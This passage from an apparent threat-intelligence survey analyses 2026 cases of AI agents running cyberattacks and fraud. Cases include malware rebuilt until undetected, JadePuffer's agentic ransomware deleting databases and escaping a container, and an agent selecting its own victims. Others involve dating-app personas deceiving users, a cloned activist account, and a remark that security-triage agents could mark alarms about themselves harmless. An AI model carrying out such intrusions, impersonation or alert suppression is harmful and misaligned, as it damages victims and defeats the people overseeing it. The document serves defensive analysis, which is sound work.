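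It isn't clear how long this loop ran. *Three hours from a stolen token to full admin* (Saxton, 2026) dates the whole campaign from March to August 2026, and Microsoft saw AI-assisted operations by the same branch of Midnight Blizzard from February. Both dates fall within the period Anthropic gives for all its cyber cases together, December 2025 to August 2026. But Anthropic doesn't say how long the loop itself ran or how many rebuilds there were. It says that the agents "were designed to continue" until the tools went undetected, which describes only the intention. The loop may have run continuously for months, or for an hour whenever something went wrong.

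Microsoft observed the group rapidly changing its main malware. This fits Anthropic's account, though a fast team of human programmers would look similar from outside. Anthropic says only that capable attackers can now, "at least in theory", get around detections faster than defenders can produce them.

Attackers' own results can be unreliable evidence of what their agents achieved. *Hackers Used Claude To Engineer 70 Antivirus Evasion Tactics, Sophos Finds* describes a criminal crew whose agents built and tested more than 70 ways of getting malware past security software. The crew claimed rising success rates, but investigators at the security firm Sophos found that the evidence didn't support them. A loop that stops when its own check reports success can stop too early if the check is wrong. GTG-20006's loop could also have worked perfectly and still not hidden the campaign, which Microsoft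 and Anthropic both eventually found.

The agents' speed may matter less than how slowly defenders respond. Saxton argues that government still takes weeks to deploy a new detection rule. An agent loop that took several days and needed a lot of human help would still stay ahead of an organisation that slow.

The ability to rewrite the malware probably came mostly from the model. Coding agents routinely change a program until it passes a test, and here the test was whether a security product raised an alarm. The operators supplied that test. Without a way to check the malware before using it, the agents would have learned of a detection only when a victim's defenders responded, and perhaps not even then, since a failed connection can have many causes. The disposable servers also helped, because losing one did the group little harm.

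A company's agent usually has neither advantage. The company can cut off its access after a single alarm, so it may never get a second attempt. The exceptions are agents that sort a company's security alerts, which might be able to read the alarms about themselves and perhaps mark them as harmless before anyone else looked.

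## Attacks left to run with little or no supervision

In February 2026, the *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio et al.) stated that nobody had reported a general-purpose AI carrying out a cyberattack from end to end. By the end of July, security firms had published several cases that came close. In these cases, the operator chose the goal and often supplied a credential or a way in, but then mostly left the agent to work on its own.

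The attacker in the Mexican breach typed more than a thousand prompts, and so may have corrected the agent's mistakes. These cases are better evidence of what agents can do alone, because if nobody was there to correct the agent, the model and its harness must have done it. But attacks described as "autonomous" can differ widely in how much the operator was involved. Some operators had only switched off the approval steps and may have typed instructions all day, while others seem to have given one order and left. Investigators who can't see the operator's prompts often can't tell which happened.

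### A database copied in under two minutes

On 10 May 2026 an attacker broke into a server running marimo, a program data scientists use to write and run code. *AI agent at the wheel* (Clark, 2026) describes the intrusion as the first that Sysdig, a cloud security company, had recorded in which an AI agent directed the attack.

The attacker took two cloud credentials from the server and used them to fetch a key from the victim's store of secrets. The key opened a gateway machine on the internal network, and from there the agent copied an internal database. The work on the gateway took 113 seconds.

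Clark says the whole attack took under an hour. The timeline in the same report runs from 18:23 to 19:32, nearly 69 minutes, but most of that was a pause. The more relevant figure for a company's own agent is the time it took to get from a working credential to the data. That was just under six minutes, from the first use of a stolen cloud credential at 19:26:31 to the last database request at 19:32:23.

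The pause is consistent with an attacker moving the stolen credentials from one set of tools to another, as Clark points out, and a person may well have moved them. Clark attributes only the later stages to the agent. Alger (2026), in *AI Agent Conducted a Cyberattack on Its Own*, does the same at first but then describes the attack as driven entirely by AI, which the evidence doesn't support.

Clark bases the case for an AI's involvement on signs that something was writing the commands during the attack. Speed alone isn't enough evidence, since conventional scripts are also fast. One batch of commands opened with a note in Chinese meaning "See what else we can do". The commands separated their results so that another program could read them, and cut long results short, which suits a model that can process only a limited amount of text. They also reused a password that had turned up seconds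 earlier.

Clark also argues, less convincingly, that the agent guessed the names of database tables from general knowledge. The names it requested roughly fit a popular program for building AI applications, though one of the tables doesn't exist in that program, and nothing on the machine identified which program the database served. But the agent had requested a list of the tables eight seconds earlier, so it may have read the names there. Either way, it was deciding what to do as it went along.

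### JadePuffer and the lost key

Sysdig's next case ended with a ransom note. In *JADEPUFFER*, Clark (2026) calls it the first documented case of "agentic ransomware", an extortion operation that a language model runs from start to finish. JadePuffer is Sysdig's name for the operator.

The agent got in through an internet-facing server running Langflow, a program for building AI applications, by exploiting a flaw that had been public for about a year. It searched the server for credentials for other systems, such as keys to AI services, cloud accounts and cryptocurrency wallets. It copied Langflow's database of users and credentials, read it and deleted the copy. Then it searched the internal network, found a file store that still had its factory password, and took a file of credentials. It also set up a scheduled job that contacted the attacker's server every half hour.

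The real target was a separate server that held a company's production databases and a service that stored its software settings. The agent logged in to the database with an administrator's credentials, attacked the settings service by several methods at once, and created an administrator account for itself there.

The agent tried to log in to the new account at 19:34:36 and failed. Twelve seconds later it was testing two possible explanations at the same time, and 31 seconds after the failure it sent a 15-line program that deleted the broken account and rebuilt it correctly. It logged in at 19:35:18. Clark argues that a person would have needed far longer to read the error, find the cause and write the correction. That seems right, although a skilled criminal might have avoided the error by bringing a tested tool. The agent responded to other failures during the session in the same way.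 When a command to delete a database failed because other data depended on it, the agent's next attempt dealt with the dependency.

Once inside, the agent encrypted all 1,342 of the service's configuration records, deleted the originals and their history, and left a ransom note. It then deleted entire databases, starting with those it rated most valuable. According to a comment in its code, it had backed them up first, but Clark found no evidence of a backup.

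A victim who paid would have got nothing back, because the agent had generated a random encryption key, displayed it once, and neither saved it nor sent it anywhere. A log of the session might in principle still contain the key, but Clark treats the records as lost. The operator might not have got anything either. The Bitcoin address in the note is used as an example in developers' manuals, and the model may have reproduced it from memory. The address is also a live wallet that has received about 46 bitcoin over the years, so the operator may conceivably own it, and Clark can't tell which explanation is right.

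The attack did work as sabotage, however. An agent that wanted only to damage the company would not have needed a key or a payment address.

### How much "end to end" leaves out

The Next Web's *Researchers say an AI agent just ran a ransomware attack* (2026) described the case as an attack with no human at the keyboard, and Happe and colleagues later wrote that a language model had performed it entirely. Clark's report also uses the term "end-to-end". But Clark said in an interview for CyberScoop's *Sysdig clocks first documented case of agentic ransomware* that a human still "set up and pointed the operation", provided the servers behind it and chose the victim.

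Aaron Walton, an analyst at the security company Expel, objected that people were applying the name JadePuffer to the agent and overlooking the person using it. In *The “first” fully agentic ransomware is here, but we aren’t panicking (yet)* (Scholes, 2026), Walton describes that person as apparently unskilled, because they let the model encrypt a system without making sure that anyone kept the keys and did not give it their own payment address.

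Clark and Walton agree on nearly all the facts. "End to end" fairly describes the steps from the break-in to the ransom note, but not the whole crime, which began when somebody picked a victim and rented servers. If Walton is right that the operator was an amateur, the case is better evidence of what the agent could do. A veteran might have written the agent a good plan, but an amateur who forgot the key probably didn't contribute much expertise on database servers. This is a guess, because Clark had no access to the operator's instructions.

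A more serious gap is that Sysdig never saw the agent find the administrator's credentials that opened the main target. Clark's report gives their origin as unknown, and CyberScoop infers that a person had obtained them in an earlier compromise. So the agent searched one network thoroughly, then entered its main target with credentials from somewhere else. JadePuffer is therefore good evidence of what an agent can do with an administrator's password, but much weaker evidence that it can obtain one. The May intrusion is better evidence of that, because there one stolen credential did lead to the next.

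The first server may have been a decoy, of the kind researchers set up to attract intruders, rather than a real business's server. Clark doesn't say so, but mentions text "planted" there, which the agent read and acted on, and describes one stolen file as a captured artifact. If the server was a decoy, the factory password was probably bait, and the agent's success in finding it is less impressive.

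Brandefense (2026) notes that the case rests on one company's research, with no confirmation from a government or any other independent authority. Sysdig hasn't named the victim, and it isn't clear which model ran the agent. CyberScoop reports evidence of several models, but the keys it cites are ones the agent was looking for on the victim's systems. Looking for a company's keys doesn't show that the agent ran on that company's models.

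The operator returned to the same Langflow server after Sysdig had published its findings. (The server was still open to the same attack, which is another hint that it was a decoy.) *JADEPUFFER evolves* (Clark, 2026) reports that the agent now had purpose-built ransomware that targeted about 180 file types, including trained AI models and their training data. The new program locked up its encryption key so that the operator could recover it later, which corrected the mistake that had made the first ransom pointless. The agent hadn't noticed that mistake during the first attack. Somebody, perhaps with an AI's help, corrected it before the second, so the agent began that attack with a finished tool.

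When this program failed to download, the agent wrote a series of scripts to get out of the isolated compartment in which Langflow was running. Each version fixed a fault in the one before, and after five minutes and 24 seconds it had one that worked. Clark rightly presents this as the same kind of repair as the 31-second one, on a harder problem. But the scripts were meant to copy the ransomware out of the compartment, and the download into the compartment had failed, so the agent may have had nothing to copy. Clark doesn't explain this or report how many files the agent encrypted.

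### One instruction by Telegram

JadePuffer's operator chose the victim, but the Chinese-speaking hacker whom Unit 42 investigated let the agent choose. The agent ran on the model DeepSeek inside an open-source harness called Hermes Agent, and the hacker sent it orders through Telegram. Unit 42 reconstructed a session from 7 May 2026 and recovered the initial task but no further input. UT Austin RSOC's *An AI ran a cyberattack campaign on its own* describes the hacker as sending one instruction and walking away. That is the most likely explanation, but Unit 42 may not have recovered every message.

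The agent first targeted Langflow, this time through a newer flaw. It downloaded public attack code, found 84 Langflow servers through a search engine for internet-connected machines, and identified one running a vulnerable version. The attack failed because it needed a setting this server didn't have. The agent noted that there were few such servers and that probably none were exploitable, and decided to look for something bigger.

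The agent then compared how widely people used ten families of products, and searched GitHub for recent attack code, sorted by popularity. It chose n8n, a program for automating office tasks. The attack combined two flaws, one rated 10 for severity, the highest possible score, and the other 9.9. The attack code had 258 stars (GitHub's equivalent of likes), and the search engine listed 647,017 installations, 25,209 of them in China. The agent sampled about 100 of the Chinese installations, checked the versions of roughly 40, and found three that were vulnerable. One of the three had the kind of web form the attack needed, but the form required a login. None of the others in the sample had an open form. The recovered session ends there.

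Both attempts failed for similar reasons. Each attack worked only against particular settings, which the agent did not properly consider until after it had chosen the program. The agent had also taken the code's stars as a sign that attackers were using it widely, but stars mostly show that programmers found the code interesting.

Unit 42 concludes that the agent failed narrowly, because it would have got into targets with weaker settings. That depends on how many such targets exist, and the agent's sample was too small to tell. If 1 in 1,000 of the Chinese installations were open (an invented figure), about 25 machines would have been vulnerable, but a random sample of 100 would miss all of them 90% of the time (0.999¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.90). A simple scanner that tried all 25,209 would have found them. Narrowing the list of targets may therefore have kept the agent from breaking in, although Unit 42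 counts it as an achievement because it compressed what it estimates as hundreds of hours of human analysis into minutes and probably saved computing costs.

### The same actor's work by hand

Meanwhile, the hacker personally attacked other targets using search engines, homemade scanners and attack code. Between them, the hacker and the agent went after more than 460 targets.

| Software attacked | Who ran the attack | Targets | Result |
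|---|---|---|---|
| Langflow | Agent | 84 servers found, one with a vulnerable version | Failed because the server lacked a necessary setting |
| n8n | Agent | About 100 sampled, three with vulnerable versions | Failed because no form was open without a login |
| Citrix remote-access gateways | Hacker | Total unknown | Data taken from three organisations |
| Marimo | Hacker | Total unknown | Commands run on 11 systems |
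| Apache Tomcat web servers | Hacker | Nine | No confirmed success |
| Windows VPN servers | Hacker | Three | No confirmed success |

Cases where the same person works both with and without an autonomous agent are rare. The comparison rules out the possibility that the agent failed because its owner had no idea how to break into systems. It also shows that the agent couldn't yet replace its owner.

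At least in those two campaigns, the hacker was better than the agent at choosing flaws that worked on the machines available. The campaigns don't show that the agent was worse at carrying out an attack, because it and the hacker attacked different things. The marimo flaw, which also let in the attacker Sysdig watched in May, works against any copy that nobody has updated. An agent ordered to attack marimo might have done as well as the hacker did.

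Success rates would help compare the agent with the hacker, but Unit 42 can't calculate them, because the agent's record consists of one session and the hacker deleted a list of targets before the investigators arrived. The hacker may also have used AI in the manual attacks. There were signs that the hacker had used OpenAI's Codex in the folders that held the attack code, though the conversations were gone, and OpenAI told Unit 42 that its safeguards had refused requests that broke its rules. The hacker also wanted some victims more than others, and spent several days adjusting the attack on a Malaysian government body. The agent had no particular target, so it had less reason to persist.

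Most of what Unit 42 knows about this case comes from the agent's worst mistake. In response to a Telegram command, the agent started a file server from the operator's home directory instead of a separate folder. Anyone on the internet could then read the operator's keys, attack scripts, target lists and the agent's own logs. The operator was otherwise careful not to leave traces, and emptied folders of attack code after use. The file server presumably did what the command asked for, but any human accomplice would have known, without being told, that the police shouldn't be able to read those files.

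### Two governments and thousands of credentials

Attackers also used Hermes against Thailand's Ministry of Finance. Between 9 and 13 July 2026, the security firm Hunt.io found the attackers' files exposed on a server in Hong Kong. Its report, *Thailand's Ministry of Finance Targeted With Hermes AI Agent Running Unattended*, says the attack was "largely driven" by the agent, whose approval points were switched off. Stolen session credentials and other traces indicated that the attackers had got into several of the ministry's systems.

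The Record's *Hackers used autonomous AI agent to spy on Thailand's finance ministry* reports that, inside the network, the agent worked without help to search internal files, collect information about the systems and look for ways to gain higher privileges. Hunt.io couldn't determine how the attackers first got in, so an expert may have done that part. The server also held scripts tailored to the ministry's systems and a previously unknown type of malware, and whoever prepared these made the agent's work easier.

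Hunt.io found no sign that anyone had taken data. This is hard to interpret, because spies often map a network before they steal from it, and Hunt.io examined the attackers' server, not the ministry's logs. The ministry hadn't acknowledged the attack and didn't answer The Record's questions. The case does show an agent finding its way around a real government network without approval for each step.

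*The Agentic AI threat cluster*, by the security company Tenable, reports that Taiwan's Ministry of Digital Affairs confirmed a "near-autonomous" attack in July 2026. In about four days, agents mapped 21 connected government systems, took over 85 accounts and copied more than 2,564 personnel records. If Tenable has the ministry's statement right, this is the best-supported theft of the group. The confirmation is stronger evidence for the theft than for the "near-autonomous" part, because a victim can count copied records more easily than it can tell how often the operator stepped in.

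Ordinary criminals made the largest haul. The Hacker News' *Autonomous AI Agents Compromise Thousands of Credentials in Under Six Hours* (2026) reported in September that Google Threat Intelligence Group had found a group that used a framework of several agents to compromise thousands of third parties' credentials. Even 2,000 credentials in six hours would be more than five a minute, too fast for anyone to have considered each one before the agents took it. But mass credential theft requires little judgement from an agent. Each credential is valuable by itself, and a mistake with one doesn't affect the rest, whereas forgetting one encryption key ruins a ransom attack.

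### Footholds handed over to agents

Unit 42's own findings changed quickly over these months. The agent it described in July had not broken into anything. On 2 September, *An AI-Assisted Cyber Attack* (Cruz, Bareil and colleagues, 2026) described an attacker whose autonomous agents had breached a company's network within hours. In November, Unit 42's *Attackers Use Autonomous AI to Target Semiconductor, Defense and Civil Society Sectors* (2026) described attackers who had achieved autonomous breaches with Cairn, another open-source framework. These were different attackers with different tools, so the three reports don't measure the progress of any one agent, but they do make the failures in May look less like a fixed limit.

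Later that month, Dekel and Fakterman (2026), in *Recent Trends and Tactics of Agentic AI Attacks*, reviewed campaigns in which autonomous agents used standard tools to move across different kinds of system. Faisal (2026), in *Hackers' AI Agents Ran Real Break-Ins at Machine Speed*, reported more than ten such campaigns between July and September 2026, with victims ranging from government bodies to farming businesses. In every case the attackers used a flaw in a web application to plant a web shell (a hidden program that lets an intruder control a web server) before handing over to the agent.

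These agents started with access that a human had given them, as a company's own agent does. A web shell is usually a worse starting point than an employee's login, since it may control only one machine with few privileges. So an agent that can get from a web shell to a company's databases could probably also reach them from a login.

In one of the attacks, the agent was active for 140 minutes over two days and mapped the victim's cloud systems, website and databases. It ran about 800 different commands, an average of one every 10.5 seconds. When a human was in control, the median gap between commands was 23.9 seconds. The two figures aren't strictly comparable, because one is a median and the other is a mean that leaves out repeated commands, but they suggest that "machine speed" was much less dramatic than it sounds. The agent's bigger advantage may have been stamina. Another campaign lasted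 12 days and involved more than 8,000 commands, which would be a lot for a person to type.

### Quick repairs and a poor grasp of the purpose

In the cases with enough detail to judge, the agents were much better at repairing a step than at considering its purpose. JadePuffer's agent rebuilt a faulty account in 31 seconds, then discarded the key that its ransom depended on. The DeepSeek agent changed targets sensibly when its first attack failed, but then published its operator's files.

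Differences in feedback probably explain part of this, as with GTG-1002's false findings. A failed login immediately produces an error message, but failing to save an encryption key produces none. The encryption still succeeds, the ransom note appears in the database, and the mistake shows only when a victim pays and asks for the data back, days later and outside the session. A file server left open to anyone also gives the agent no sign that something is wrong.

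The operators' instructions may also be to blame. If JadePuffer's operator only told the agent to encrypt the records and leave a note, the agent did as it was told and the bad judgement was mostly the operator's. Even then, a competent accomplice would have asked who was keeping the key. Sysdig never saw the instructions, so there is no way to tell how much of the blame belongs to the agent.

Bungled operations are probably overrepresented here too. Investigators learned of the DeepSeek campaign and the Thai attack from servers that a person or an agent had left open, and JadePuffer's agent may have entered a decoy system. The true ratio of quick repairs to foolish plans could therefore be higher than these cases suggest.

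How much this weakness would protect a company from an agent working inside it depends on the agent's goal. It would offer little protection against an agent trying to delete the company's databases or copy them elsewhere, since progress toward either goal is easy to check at each step. It would matter more if the agent also had to stay hidden, which the agents in these attacks did badly. JadePuffer's agent explained its plans in comments in its attack code, and Unit 42 found similar notes in scripts from the July to September campaigns.

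Counting on agents to stay this careless would be risky. The hacker in Unit 42's July report tried several companies' models and, in Unit 42's judgement, settled on DeepSeek because it was the most permissive. An operator who chooses a model because it will help with crime may well end up with a less capable one than honest companies use.

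## Fraud and impersonation carried out with agents

Apart from sending phishing emails and writing ransom notes, the agents in the intrusion cases mostly dealt with machines. An agent abusing its position inside a company might also have to deal with people. It might need a manager to approve wider access, or an administrator might ask why it copied a customer table. Fraud consists of deceiving people, so it is the obvious place to look for evidence that agents can handle these situations.

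Much of that evidence comes from cases where a model writes or translates a message for a fraudster, and a human reads it, perhaps changes it and decides whether to send it. Only cases where the model reads the victim's replies and answers them without a human in between show whether it can keep up a lie on its own.

### Translation and drafting for scammers

Most of the scam cases that OpenAI has published involve writing for humans. OpenAI (2025) describes a network, probably in Cambodia, that offered people high pay for trivial jobs such as liking social media posts. The network used ChatGPT mostly for translation, and wrote to people in languages including German and Kinyarwanda. The fake lawyers in OpenAI's February 2026 report, who posed as at least six firms, also used ChatGPT most often to translate messages to and from their targets. OpenAI's *Scam operations* (2025) describes networks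 in Cambodia, Myanmar and Nigeria that also used it for scripts and impersonation.

OpenAI's *Disrupting a Criminal Scam Operation* (2026), published in July, describes a larger Cambodian operation that combined investment, romance and gambling scams with impersonation of the police. According to IT之家's *ChatGPT成诈骗工具，OpenAI重拳出击* (2026), its members used ChatGPT to create false identities, translate scam messages, draft internal notices and translate conversations among the staff. OpenAI gives no percentages for any of these networks, so the share of use that was translation can't be stated more precisely than "most".

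Translation by an AI agent lets scammers cheat people in languages they don't speak. The translation may be essential to the fraud, but the scammer still does the lying, so this use doesn't show that the agent could deceive people on its own.

The fake dating agency in OpenAI's February report automated part of its conversations with the young men it targeted in Indonesia. Men who clicked on its advertisements met a chatbot posing as a flirtatious receptionist, which asked them to choose from a menu of women and relationships. It then sent them to Telegram, where human scammers worked alongside automated replies. A "mentor" using ChatGPT then pressed each man to pay for a series of "missions", and finally to pay a larger sum that the scammers called the "kill".

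The chatbot handled the easiest step, because a man who has just clicked on an advertisement for a dating agency needs little persuading to look at what it offers. People were much more involved once large payments were at stake. OpenAI's account doesn't show whether the scammers had found that the chatbot couldn't close a sale, or whether they had staff available and didn't want to risk the money.

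### Dating apps with 4,700 invented people

The best evidence of a model running the deception itself comes from Anthropic's September 2026 report, in its only case under scams and fraud. A Chinese app studio, GTG-15001, built more than 20 dating apps with Claude's help and advertised them as having only human members. Claude ran about three in four of the profiles users saw. Over two weeks in April 2026, more than 4,700 of these personas talked to at least 25,000 people and sent roughly 2.36 million messages.

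That is about two messages a second, day and night, and no more than about 94 per person on average. The personas ran autonomously, with nobody approving each reply. Eight months earlier, Anthropic had described a Telegram bot with more than 10,000 monthly users that it said was marketed for romance scams. That bot wrote messages for its users to send, whereas the studio let the model talk to victims directly.

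The studio still supplied most of the plan. It told the personas never to admit that they were automated, to deflect requests for photos or video calls, and to move through a fixed sequence of conversational stages. Separate software invented likes and visitors, and kept track of which users had begun to suspect a bot. For users who wanted proof, the studio hired real people to make live video calls and follow them on social media. (Those workers had their own AI help. A smaller model from another company suggested three replies, and the worker tapped one.)

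The personas also had a fairly easy goal. Users bought coins to keep matching and sending messages, so a persona only had to keep them interested, which takes much less persuasion than getting someone to transfer their savings. Plenty of people chat at length with companion bots they know are bots, so a long conversation doesn't prove the user was fooled. Anthropic doesn't report how many users grew suspicious or how much they spent.

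It isn't clear that Claude was deceiving anyone knowingly, either. Its instructions looked like those for an ordinary role-play app, and the conversations didn't show the payments or the false advertising. So the case is mostly evidence that the model can stay in character, which is only one of the skills a fraudster needs. But in a small number of the exchanges Anthropic sampled, including some in which the user had disclosed a serious illness or acute distress, the model's reasoning identified the harm and the model stayed in character anyway. Those exchanges are closer to what a deceptive agent would have to do, but Anthropic doesn't say how many there were or what the model wrote next.

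### Writing as a man his contacts knew

Impersonating a real person to people who know him should be harder than playing a dating persona, who can be anyone because the user has never met her. An agent attempted such an impersonation in GTG-84006, an influence operation that Anthropic links to the Mojahedin (MEK), an exiled Iranian opposition group.

The operators had the agent clone a real activist's Telegram account and told the agent that it was now him. It read roughly 8,400 of his posts to learn his style, then held live political conversations with his contacts, some of them inside Iran. As far as Anthropic knows, the contacts did not know an AI was involved. The operation also sent an invented news headline to more than 30 of them at once and analysed about 52,000 archived messages to build psychological profiles of dozens of people.

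The agent kept long-term memory files, so it could continue producing content without a person directing each session. But a committee approved material and reviewers corrected it. Anthropic doesn't say whether the committee or reviewers checked the live conversations, so the agent may have had more help with those than the description suggests.

GTG-14010, a Chinese operation that tried to recruit informants in Syria, kept a human in the conversation, but the operator spoke no Arabic. Claude drafted the approaches in Syrian dialect, translated the replies as they arrived, advised on what to say next and played an expert who checked the messages for mistakes. It was helping to decide how to win somebody's trust as well as translating. Claude refused several of the most serious requests. Anthropic doesn't report whether anyone agreed to inform.

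GTG-84006 is probably the fraud or influence case that applies best to a company's own agent. An assistant that manages an executive's email has years of sent messages to imitate, can write from the real address, and would know who approves payments and what the executive usually says to them. A colleague can guard against this by ringing the executive to check, which somebody in Iran talking to an exiled activist may be less able to do.

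### Remote jobs held with a model's help

North Korea has long placed workers in remote technology jobs abroad under false names, to earn money for its weapons programmes. It used to give them years of training. In August 2025, Anthropic reported that many accounts linked to the scheme belonged to people who apparently couldn't write basic code or a professional email without Claude. They used it to invent work histories, prepare for interviews, pass coding tests and then do the job.

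Anthropic reported that programming made up 90% of this use (61% on the visible parts of websites and apps, 3% on the systems behind them, and 26% on scripts and general coding) and interview preparation the other 10%. About 80% of all use was consistent with someone who already had a job, so the model was mostly used to produce real work for employers who were apparently satisfied with it. The deception was about who the employee was, and a human had to maintain it every day.

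Anthropic may overstate how helpless the workers were. People ask chatbots many things they could work out for themselves, so the workers' questions aren't a reliable measure of their skill. Still, Anthropic's reconstructed examples include a worker asking what a smiley face meant, which suggests little experience of office life.

A company's agent already has the job and doesn't need a false CV, so the employers' behavior may be more relevant here. They seem to have had little reason to ask who was writing a worker's code if the code was good enough. An agent that does its assigned work well might attract as little attention, although a company can log everything its agent does much more easily than it can watch a person at home.

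### False accounts and intercepted identity checks

Some fraud needs hardly any conversation. GTG-50020, the Russian-speaking criminal who later attacked AI companies, ran what Anthropic calls a "fraud account factory". Bots signed up for accounts with exchanges and online marketplaces, passed the identity checks and stored the verified accounts for later use. The operator also sent victims to imitation verification sites, where they completed a real identity check while the operator captured their documents and took over the verified session.

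The imitation sites fooled victims with a copied web page, a trick much older than language models. The account factory had to fool a sign-up process. Anthropic doesn't say how many accounts the bots opened, or whether an agent made decisions or only ran a script that it or the operator had written. The operation also relied on commercial services that the operator had to find and pay for.

This case weakens the reassurance that agents acting unasked would need human accomplices to get accounts and use stolen money. Software can evidently do some of the accomplices' work. But someone still has to supply identities that pass the check, and here the operator stole them from real people.

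### Messages counted and victims persuaded

The published figures mostly describe what the fraudsters produced.

| Case | Who dealt with the victims | What the developer counted or estimated | Known losses |
|---|---|---|---|
| GTG-15001, dating apps | Claude, with hired people for video calls | 2.36 million messages to at least 25,000 people | None published |
| GTG-84006, cloned activist | An agent | More than 30 contacts sent a false headline | Effect on contacts unknown |
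| Indonesian dating scam | A chatbot, then people and automated replies | Hundreds of targets at a time, judging by the scammers' messages | Thousands of dollars a day, unverified |
| Fake lawyers | People using ChatGPT | At least six false firms | Thousands of dollars from individual victims, unverified |
| Cambodian network, July 2026 | Scammers using ChatGPT | No number of victims | Total unknown; scammers mentioned victims losing thousands of dollars |
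| North Korean workers | People using Claude | Share of use by task | No figure for the AI-assisted part |
| GTG-50020, account fraud | Bots and imitation websites | No number of accounts | None published |

(The FBI puts the North Korean scheme's income at hundreds of millions of dollars a year, but that isn't a measure of what Claude added. Even the individual sums need care. OpenAI quotes a demand for 20.5 million rupiah from the dating scam and converts it to $12,000, when it was worth about $1,200.)

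Publishing a lot of material is poor evidence that an operation persuaded anyone. Anthropic also caught a French advertising agency that had published at least 8,913 articles in about 20 languages on some 70 false news sites, and most of those it identified drew little visible response. OpenAI found that some AI-written posts received tens of thousands of views while others from the same batch received almost none. It thinks the popularity of the accounts that posted them mattered more than the text. It also thinks targeted advertisements were key to the Indonesian scam's reach.

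A successful scam is weak evidence of an agent's persuasive skill, and failed scams are not very reassuring either. A scammer has to pay to reach people and earn each stranger's trust from nothing. A company's agent writes from a known account to people who expect to hear from it, so it could get a request approved even if it were a mediocre liar.

### Why the evidence is thinner than for intrusion

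The developer's logs show whether a stolen password worked, but not whether a scam target believed the lie. The developer may see friendly replies, but the payment goes through a bank or an app store, and a target who stops replying may have recognized the scam or just lost interest. Someone who loses money to a romance scam is also less likely than a hacked company to hire investigators, and may never learn that an AI wrote the messages.

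Translation is hard to investigate, even for the developer. Nimmo and colleagues place it in a "gray zone" because the same request can come from a scammer or an honest user. A developer that sees only a romantic message to translate can't tell whether it is part of a fraud, let alone whether the fraud worked.

Scam networks may also have had little reason to automate the hardest conversations. They already employ many people, and some of the material from the July network concerned human trafficking and forced criminal work. Humans still handle the larger payments, but if labour is that cheap, this doesn't show that a model would handle them badly. Skilled hackers are scarcer, so a criminal has more to gain from using an agent to do their work.

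The larger gap is that the agents did only part of a fraudster's work. A fraudster must know the truth, decide what to hide, keep the story consistent and notice when the other person has doubts. In the dating apps, the studio made the plan, other software watched for suspicion and hired people provided the proof, so Claude only handled the conversations. The activist's impersonator came closer to doing the whole job, but its operators chose the identity and the purpose. No fraud case here is as complete as the intrusions in which an agent found a credential, worked out what it gave access to and took the data.

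Scammers can also choose their victims by approaching thousands of people and continuing with those who respond, much as the thieves with stolen tokens ended up at careless companies. An agent that has to convince one particular administrator can't do that. The dating-app studio's record of which users became suspicious, and how soon, would help show how convincing the personas were, but Anthropic hasn't published any figures from it.

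## How much of the ability belongs to the model, the harness and the human

An agent that steals data needs a model to choose the steps, a harness to carry them out, a human who wants the data and a victim with a weakness. Who supplied each part varied from case to case, but the intrusions followed a rough pattern.

| Part of the operation | Usual supplier | Variations |
|---|---|---|
| Goal | Human | Agents set smaller goals along the way, as Claude did with the Monterrey water controls |
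| Target | Human | The DeepSeek agent searched for its own victims |
| First access | Human or model, using a weakness in the victim's systems | ShinyHunters affiliates brought stolen credentials; JadePuffer's agent used a known flaw |
| Tools | Harness, mostly with free programs | Models wrote more code when those programs fell short |
| Memory | Harness stored the notes and the model wrote many of them | GTG-10007's operators added standing instructions |
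| Checking | Human at first, software increasingly | GTG-1002's operators checked findings themselves; GTG-10007's had a laboratory |
| Retries | Model and harness | The attacker in Mexico often typed the next prompt |
| Use of the proceeds | Human | GTG-2002's agent priced the data and drafted the ransom notes |

Humans did most of the work at the start and end of an operation, and models did most of it in the middle. Their shares are hard to express as percentages because the parts only work together. YAC News' *ARTEX AI hacking tool copies still circulate, FBI alert says* (2026) notes that ARTEX, one of the attack frameworks Google warned about in October, contains no AI model of its own. It does nothing until a model is connected, and a model without a harness only produces text. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a model and a harness together carry out 60 thefts. Removing either one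 would prevent all 60, so each would get credit for 60, for a total of 120. It is more useful to ask how the results change when one part gets better or worse, and how hard that part is to replace.

### How a little help can nearly double an agent's success

Suppose an attack has five stages, all of which must succeed, and an agent has an 80% chance of completing each one. If the stages are independent, the agent succeeds in 33% of attacks (0.8⁵). If a human can rescue half of the failed stages, each stage succeeds 90% of the time (80% plus half of the remaining 20%), and the whole attack succeeds 59% of the time (0.9⁵).

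The human does very little to achieve this. An attack runs into about 0.8 failures on average, so the human steps in less than once per attack. That would be a tiny share of the working time, much like the few minutes that GTG-1002's operators spent on each break-in, yet 26 of every 59 successes (44%) needed the human. The human's share of the credit therefore depends on whether it is measured by time or by successes.

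Better models shrink the human's part.

| Agent's chance at each stage | Success alone | Success with the human | Successes that needed the human |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 3% | 24% | 87% |
| 80% | 33% | 59% | 44% |
| 95% | 77% | 88% | 12% |
| 99% | 95% | 98% | 2% |

The human's skill matters too. Someone who can fix only one failure in ten raises the 80% agent's success rate from 33% to 37%. So experts should get much better results than novices from a mediocre model, but only slightly better results from an excellent one.

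Real failures aren't independent. If a victim's login page requires a second code that the attacker doesn't have, the agent will probably fail there however often it tries, and the human may not be able to help. But an operator who doesn't care whom to rob can make up for the lack of human help by attacking more victims. Attacking three victims gives the unaided 80% agent a 70% chance of at least one success, which is better than its 59% chance against one victim with human help. An agent working inside a company can't do this, because it has only one possible victim.

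### What attackers typed

Coding agents leave records of their prompts on the machines that run them. In August 2026 Cisco Talos, Cisco's threat-research group, published an analysis of such records from attackers' machines, along with instruction files, logs and stolen data. Axios' *Hackers' AI chat logs reveal evolving tactics* (2026) reported that Talos had the material because the attackers had exposed it online by mistake. The attackers had mostly used closed models, which the companies that develop them run on their own computers.

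Talos calls its collection significant but doesn't give its size or say how often humans stepped in overall. The amount of human intervention varied from case to case.

| Operator | Records | What the human supplied | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bulk-mail sender | Five sessions | Desired outcomes, ideas for the design and complaints about implausible results | A large mail system with persistent faults |
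| Brazilian Portuguese speaker testing websites | 64 sessions with more than 500 shell commands | Desired outcomes and some test results | About 1.9 million passwords tried in one attack without a successful login |
| Chinese speaker attacking AI and video services | Two sessions with more than 4,200 tool actions | The goal, credentials and occasional hints | Access to camera recordings, but a failed attempt to take over a server |
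| Spanish speaker attacking apps on Telegram | Instructions, conversations and the agent's reports | Guidance at first, then a list of targets | A stolen database with more than 1,300 users, among other thefts |
| French speaker collecting credentials | Instructions, tools and output, but no conversations | Standing instructions and advance approval for 121 types of command | Data from 54 systems, out of 9,180 on the target list |

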